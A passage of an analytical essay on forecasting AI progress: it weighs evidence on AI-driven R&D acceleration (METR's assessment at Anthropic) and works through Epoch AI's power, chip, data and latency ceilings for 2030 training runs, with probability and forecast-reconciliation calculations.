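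Davidson's argument from the maximum speed is weaker. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This conclusion relies on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers. The maximum speed also depends on the weights in the formula, so even agreement on the elasticity wouldn't settle the dispute. Davidson sets the weights at one half each for simplicity. At the manufacturing elasticity, giving compute a weight of 0.7 lowers the maximum from about 6 to 2.4, and a weight of 0.3 raises it to 20.

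Neither side claims certainty. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware. At a growth rate of 14-fold a year (5-fold from physical compute and 2.8-fold from software), that increase would take a little over four years. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

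### Evidence from Anthropic

This debate had little direct evidence until 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on an index that merges many benchmarks. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration and thinks that other factors contributed in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

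The evidence has gaps. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

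Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, calculates that doubling the pace requires software to improve more than twice as fast, because physical compute is still growing at its old rate. Software must improve three times as fast if it and hardware used to contribute equally, or two and a half times as fast if software contributed two thirds. The computation needed for a given result would then halve about every three months instead of every eight. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, research labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up, about six- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold.

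Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who stresses that colleagues disagree, finds that if each line is worth as much as before, every economic model he tried implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. This is compatible with Cotra's figure but is a much weaker claim.

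The main challenge to METR's 80% figure concerns chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more computers for experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, and concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. In this model, tripling the speed of software progress takes 7.4 times as much labour if research compute stays the same, but only 3 times as much if research compute also triples. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because experiments use far more of a developer's research compute than final training runs do. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration at Anthropic still needed chips, and a limit on chips would slow it.

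A doubled pace also doesn't show that progress feeds on itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a test similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = (gain in research productivity from better AI × share of that gain that reaches the next system) / increase in difficulty

Suppose a step forward in AI makes research 30% more productive, 80% of that gain survives review and testing, and the next step is 20% harder. R, the surviving gain divided by the added difficulty, is then 0.24 / 0.20, or 1.2, and each step speeds up the one after it. If only 60% of the gain survives, R is 0.9 and the effect fades. In Burtsev's basic model, more compute speeds up progress without changing R, so a year of fast progress isn't enough to show whether R is above 1. An analyst would have to measure R over several generations of models.

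The assessment is some evidence against the lowest estimates of elasticity. If hardware and software used to contribute equally and research compute hasn't sped up, METR's central figure requires software progress to be three times as fast as before, which is impossible at an elasticity of 0.5. But an overall pace 1.4 times the old one requires software progress to be only 1.8 times as fast, which is possible at every elasticity in the table. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were three times the old one. Software progress would then be five times as fast, close to the maximum of six at the manufacturing elasticity, and would have taken about 1,700 times as much research labour, compared with 25 times at an elasticity of 1.

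## Combining limits and assigning probabilities

Better software makes each FLOP more useful, but the number of FLOP in a training run still depends on power, chips, data and time together. A forecaster who has estimated each ceiling separately has to combine these uncertain estimates. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* is a 2024 example with enough detail to redo the calculation.

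### Four ceilings in one unit

Epoch AI converted every limit into the largest training run it would allow in 2030.

*Power.* An H100 with its overheads draws 1,700 watts and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expected the chips of 2030 to do four times as much per watt, and it assumed elsewhere that real runs reach 40% of rated speed. A 5-gigawatt site running for 300 days (2.6 × 10⁷ seconds) then performs

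5 × 10⁹ × 4 × (2 × 10¹⁵ / 1,700) × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Developers can also link several sites. Epoch AI expected US data-centre capacity to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 of the 90 going to uses other than AI. If the largest company gets a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and puts 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have 8 gigawatts.

*Chips.* Sixteen million H100s working at 40% of rated speed for six months would perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's middle estimate was that a single developer could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

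*Data.* At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest training run that the available text allows, in FLOP, is 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens. A 50-fold range in the amount of text therefore becomes a range of about 2,500-fold in FLOP.

*Latency.* A model reads its training text in batches and updates its parameters after each one, so the batches have to follow one another. Every batch passes forwards and backwards through all the model's layers, and the chips exchange results at each layer. These exchanges take time however many chips the developer owns:

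shortest possible run = delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

In Epoch AI's simplest case, the delay is 120 microseconds per layer, so a model with 900 layers needs at least 0.11 seconds per batch and can process about 220 million batches in nine months. If each batch has 60 million tokens, the speculated size for GPT-4, the model processes 1.3 × 10¹⁶ tokens. That corresponds to a training run of about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Communication between servers takes longer than communication within one, but larger models can probably use larger batches. Allowing for both, Epoch AI put the ceiling between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

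The table gives Epoch AI's 80% ranges. The last two columns use a log-normal distribution for each range, meaning the logarithm of the ceiling follows a bell curve.

| Limit | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Midpoint | Chance of allowing 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 50% |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ | 80% |
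| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ | 82% |
| Latency | Up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 2 × 10³¹ | Over 99% |

A single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts would allow a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's model uses the larger of the single-campus and linked-site figures as the power ceiling, after checking that the links between sites can carry enough data. The smallest of the four ceilings sets the largest feasible run. That is the power ceiling, and its midpoint is the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI published.

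### Later reports and later data

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projected a run of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 and power of about 10 gigawatts for the largest runs. The 2024 study had a run with twice the computation using only 6 gigawatts. Run length can account for the difference. The 2024 study allowed about 216 days for a run, while the 2025 report cited reports that leading runs had settled at around two months. Scaling the 2024 power figure to half the computation in 60 days gives 6 × ½ × 216/60, or about 11 gigawatts. The 2025 report found no technical obstacle that would clearly stop the trend before 2030 and called investment the largest uncertainty.

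Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, also find exponential growth technically feasible until around 2030. They extrapolate fivefold annual growth to training runs about 3,000 times larger than today's, or roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This finding is only partly independent of Epoch AI, because one of its researchers belongs to the writing group and it supplied some of the trend data. The report sets out four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and calls all four plausible without assigning them probabilities.

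Two of the growth rates behind the 2024 ceilings can be compared with figures from 2026. Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that each chip would get 44% faster a year, so the total computing power of new chips would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Actual growth since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold a year, within that range. The power assumption matches the newer figures less well. Epoch AI considered growth of 10% to 30% a year achievable for US data-centre capacity. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that demand will rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027, or 46% a year, even though it predicts that only 50–60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time.

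Epoch AI based its estimate of feasible growth on utilities' and analysts' forecasts of actual growth, and warned that this was arguably conservative. The ceiling that determined the 2024 result was therefore probably too low, as with the 2009 solar outlook.

### The smallest of several uncertain ceilings

Suppose that the power ceiling is equally likely to be 100 or 200 gigawatts, and that the same is true of the chip ceiling. Each averages 150, so it is tempting to conclude that a scenario can reach 150 gigawatts on average. But if the two are independent, both are 200 only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters at least one is 100, and the average of the smaller ceiling is

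¼ × 200 + ¾ × 100 = 125

If one cause moves both ceilings, so that they are always high or low together, the average is 150. If one is high whenever the other is low, the average is 100.

The same effect lowers the 2024 result. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is feasible only if all four ceilings allow it. If the ceilings are independent, the probability is 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.82, or about one third, and a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP has an even chance of being feasible. If the ceilings are perfectly correlated, the probability for the larger run rises to its maximum of 50%, the figure for power alone. Epoch AI described models on this scale as "very likely" possible by 2030, which is more confident than its own ranges support. The 2026 data suggest a higher power ceiling, which would justify more confidence.

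The ceilings share causes. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in chip production and growth in data-centre power, reasoning that investors who pay for chips will also pay for power. It linked the length of training runs to both, since developers short of chips or power can train for longer. A longer run raises the power, chip and latency ceilings at once but does not add training text. Other ceilings can move in opposite directions, as when memory and processor makers compete for the same EUV tools.

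Shared causes can also make several inputs fall short at once. If investors lose confidence, orders for chips, turbines and buildings fall together. A forecaster who treats the ceilings as independent will underestimate both the chance that everything goes well and the chance that everything falls short.

### From a ceiling to a probability

A comparison of two central estimates gives a yes or no, but the uncertainty in both allows a probability. Suppose that a scenario needs 100 gigawatts, give or take a factor of 1.25, and that the ceiling is 120 gigawatts, give or take a factor of 1.5. These numbers are illustrative. "Give or take a factor of 1.25" means that the logarithm of the requirement has a standard deviation of ln 1.25, so the true value lies between 80 and 125 about two times in three. If both quantities are log-normal and independent, the probability that the ceiling exceeds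 the requirement is

P = Φ( ln(120/100) / √( (ln 1.25)² + (ln 1.5)² ) )

Φ(z) is the share of the area under a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. Here z is 0.182 / 0.463 = 0.39, so P is about 0.65.

| Change to the example | Probability that the scenario is feasible |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Ceiling of 150 gigawatts | 0.81 |
| Ceiling of 80 gigawatts | 0.31 |
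| Ceiling uncertain by a factor of 2 | 0.60 |
| The two factors describe 80% ranges | 0.69 |
| Requirement and ceiling have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.70 |
| A second, independent ceiling with the same figures | 0.46 |
| A second ceiling, with a correlation of 0.5 to the first | 0.52 |

The second ceiling matters more than most of the other changes, although on its own it looks no more restrictive than the first. The choice of range also matters. Forecasters often write "give or take" without saying whether the range has a two-in-three or a four-in-five chance of containing the true value, and here the two readings differ by four percentage points.

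Uncertainty also makes scenarios hard to reject. With these spreads, a scenario that needs 25% more than the ceiling still has a 31% chance of being feasible. The probability falls below 5% only when the requirement is more than twice the ceiling. The London Economics International test of chip supply would have been better with a calculation like this, because a realistic spread on the growth rate of AI chips would have put the utilities' forecasts well within the feasible range.

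The result is the probability that a scenario is feasible, which is higher than the probability that it happens. If companies would choose to build the 100 gigawatts in 60% of the cases where they could, the probability of the scenario is 0.65 × 0.6, or 0.39. The formula also leaves out errors in the set-up, such as a missing overhead or a ceiling based on outdated assumptions, so a spread based on the inputs alone is usually too narrow.

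### One supercomputer, three balances

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading supercomputer in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. A forecaster can test this one projection against several upper limits.

*Chips.* The study estimates that manufacturers will make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips a year by 2030, so the machine would take between 1% and 27% of a year's output. A count of chips ignores the extra silicon that faster chips may need, so the comparison can also be made in power. The machine's 9 gigawatts is about 5% of the combined power draw of the chips that EUV tools could make in 2030, so the projection easily passes this check.

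The $200 billion cost is in 2025 dollars and covers chips, servers and networking. It excludes the data-centre building, which the study puts at about $10 billion per gigawatt, or $90 billion more. It also excludes power generation, which adds $14 to $32 billion for 9 gigawatts at the $1,500 to $3,500 per kilowatt that Patel gives for gas plants and on-site equipment. These additions bring the total to $300 to $320 billion, before an electricity bill of about $5 billion a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

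Even $200 billion may be low, since prices of $41 to $50 billion per gigawatt would put the machine's cost at $370 to $450 billion. If the four largest spenders invest $1.56 trillion in 2030, an average of $390 billion each, one company would have to spend most of a year's capital budget on this machine, or more than all of it, unless it spread the cost over several years. The study compares the $200 billion with the $500 billion OpenAI planned to spend on Stargate over four years, which is a fairer test than a single year's budget.

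*Power.* According to the study, this is the hardest requirement. Epoch AI's data on the largest AI data centres put xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in June 2026, while the study's extrapolation for that month was 600. The actual gap is larger, because Epoch AI's figure counts only the computing equipment and the study's includes cooling. The power of the largest site had doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace it would reach 4.7 gigawatts by May 2028, but the largest site that Epoch AI expects by then, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, has 2.3. Known plans are therefore close to the study's projection of 2 gigawatts for June 2028.

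One site would still have to grow fourfold in the following two years to reach 9 gigawatts. A company can reach that total sooner across several sites. SemiAnalysis argues that SpaceX, which owns xAI, could have more than 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. The projection is therefore more believable for several linked sites than for a single one.

### Making separate forecasts add up

The power figure in this projection has another problem, which can be found without outside data. A computer's performance equals its power multiplied by its efficiency, so the growth factor for performance must equal the product of the other two. The study estimates the three separately, at 2.5-fold a year for performance, 2.0-fold for power and 1.34-fold for efficiency, but the product of the last two is 2.68. Starting from 300 megawatts in March 2025, the power trend alone leads to 11 gigawatts in June 2030,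 while the trends in performance and efficiency imply 8 gigawatts.

Forecast reconciliation is a method for removing such conflicts. It adjusts all the forecasts as little as possible until they satisfy the identity, and it moves the least certain ones most. Suppose that one analyst forecasts 30 gigawatts for training and 50 for inference, and another forecasts a total of 100. The standard errors are 5, 10 and 10 gigawatts. The gap between the total and the sum of the parts is 20, and each forecast absorbs a share of it:

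share of gap = its own variance / sum of all the variances

The variances are 25, 100 and 100, which sum to 225.

| Gigawatts | Original forecast | Share of the gap | Reconciled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 | 25/225 | 32.2 |
| Inference | 50 | 100/225 | 58.9 |
| Total | 100 | 100/225 | 91.1 |

If the errors are independent and the standard errors are right, the standard error of the total falls from 10 gigawatts to 7.5, because the forecasts of the parts also provide information about the total.

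Reconciliation also always reduces the combined error of the forecasts, measured by squaring each forecast's error, dividing it by that forecast's variance, and summing the results. Because the true values for training and inference must add up to the true total, this sum falls by the gap squared divided by 225, here 1.78, whatever the outcome. A single forecast can still get worse. If the outcome is 30 gigawatts for training and 45 for inference, the sum falls from 6.5 to 4.7 and the error in the total shrinks from 25 gigawatts to 16, but the error in inference grows from 5 to 14.

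Applying the method to the logarithms of the study's growth rates, with its 90% intervals as the measure of uncertainty, changes the rate for power the most, because its interval of 1.6 to 2.2 is the widest. The reconciled rates are 2.52-fold a year for performance, 1.90 for power and 1.33 for efficiency. At these rates, power reaches 8.7 gigawatts in June 2030, which agrees with the published figure of 9. Rounding may explain part of the original conflict, since the study also gives a doubling time for power of 13 months, or 1.9-fold growth a year.

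Reconciliation works only when the forecasts are of the same quantity. A gap of 20 gigawatts is unsurprising when the combined standard error is 15, but a gap several times the standard error suggests that one forecast is of peak power and the other of average power, or that only one includes cryptocurrency mining. The method would split such a gap between the forecasts, which would hide the mismatch. Two forecasts built on the same shipment data share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

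### When supply responds to demand

All these calculations set ceilings first and then compare a scenario with them. This works well over a short period, as a forecast made for the AI 2027 scenario illustrates. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated the world's supply of AI computing power until the end of 2027, when the scenario has AI systems automating AI research. Raw packaging and memory capacity double each year in the forecast, but more difficult manufacturing reduces growth in chip production to 1.65-fold. Better chips multiply this growth by 1.35, so computing power grows about 2.25-fold a year.

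| Quantity | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 20 million |
| World stock, end of 2027 | 100 million | 134 million, if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year |
| Power for that stock, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | 30 gigawatts |
| Power, end of 2027 | 62 gigawatts | 119 gigawatts, on the same trend |
| Data-centre spending in 2027 | $1 trillion | Over $1 trillion for the largest cloud companies |

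The stock forecast has been accurate so far and may prove slightly low. The power forecast is about half of what Epoch AI's figures imply, mainly because Dean assumes less power per unit of computing. Dean calculates that the 50 gigawatts expected in the United States is about 3.5% of the country's total generating capacity. It is about 10% of the country's average output of 477 gigawatts.

Very little of the supply forecast depends on the scenario's account of rapid AI progress. Automated chip design raises the average chip's efficiency in 2027 to 2.4 times the H100's, compared with 2.2 times on the ordinary trend. Someone who rejects the scenario can therefore still accept the supply forecast, and the forecast's accuracy so far is little evidence about whether AI will automate research. The later parts are different, as Dean acknowledges, because the leading company's revenue and use of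 computing in 2027 depend heavily on what its AI systems can do by then.

The fixed growth rates also apply only through 2027, after which Dean expects wafer supply to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year. Whether that happens depends on how much capacity chip makers build in response to demand, which fixed rates don't account for.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, treats investment and AI progress as a feedback loop. Investment pays for chips, factories and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more kinds of work, which raises output, and part of the extra output is invested again. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion expensive, and limits on energy and hardware efficiency. Users can change all these settings to see how they affect growth and investment.

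The best level of AI investment can be far above a fixed budget. Epoch AI reports that in a simplified model where a large enough training run can automate all work, it soon exceeds 10% of world output. That is over $11 trillion a year, about seven times what the four largest spenders would invest in 2030 on the slower path. Epoch AI's 2024 study gives a simpler version of the reasoning. If full automation would make people vastly richer, and they discount the future by 2% a year, it would be worth giving up 26% of consumption every year to get it in 20 years instead of 30. Epoch AI calls the assumptions aggressive.

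These results describe what would be best for society and are not a forecast of what companies will do. In *GATE*, a single planner chooses all investment to benefit a typical household, and in the basic version the planner knows the future. Real investors don't know whether the next model will automate anything, and competitors and customers capture much of the benefit of their investment. Optional settings allow for both problems, and uncertainty in particular should reduce investment. The model also leaves out the supply and quality of data and treats all software progress as one number.

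Adjustment costs normally make rapid expansion expensive, but no price that buyers have offered so far has been enough to get a turbine with a three-year lead time delivered in one year. Even if ASML expanded by 30% every year, the 2030 ceiling on AI chips would rise by only about a quarter. For dates that close, a fixed ceiling with a realistic uncertainty range is the better tool. For 2040, the investment response matters more than any ceiling calculated from today's equipment, because companies will have had time to build several generations of factories and power plants.
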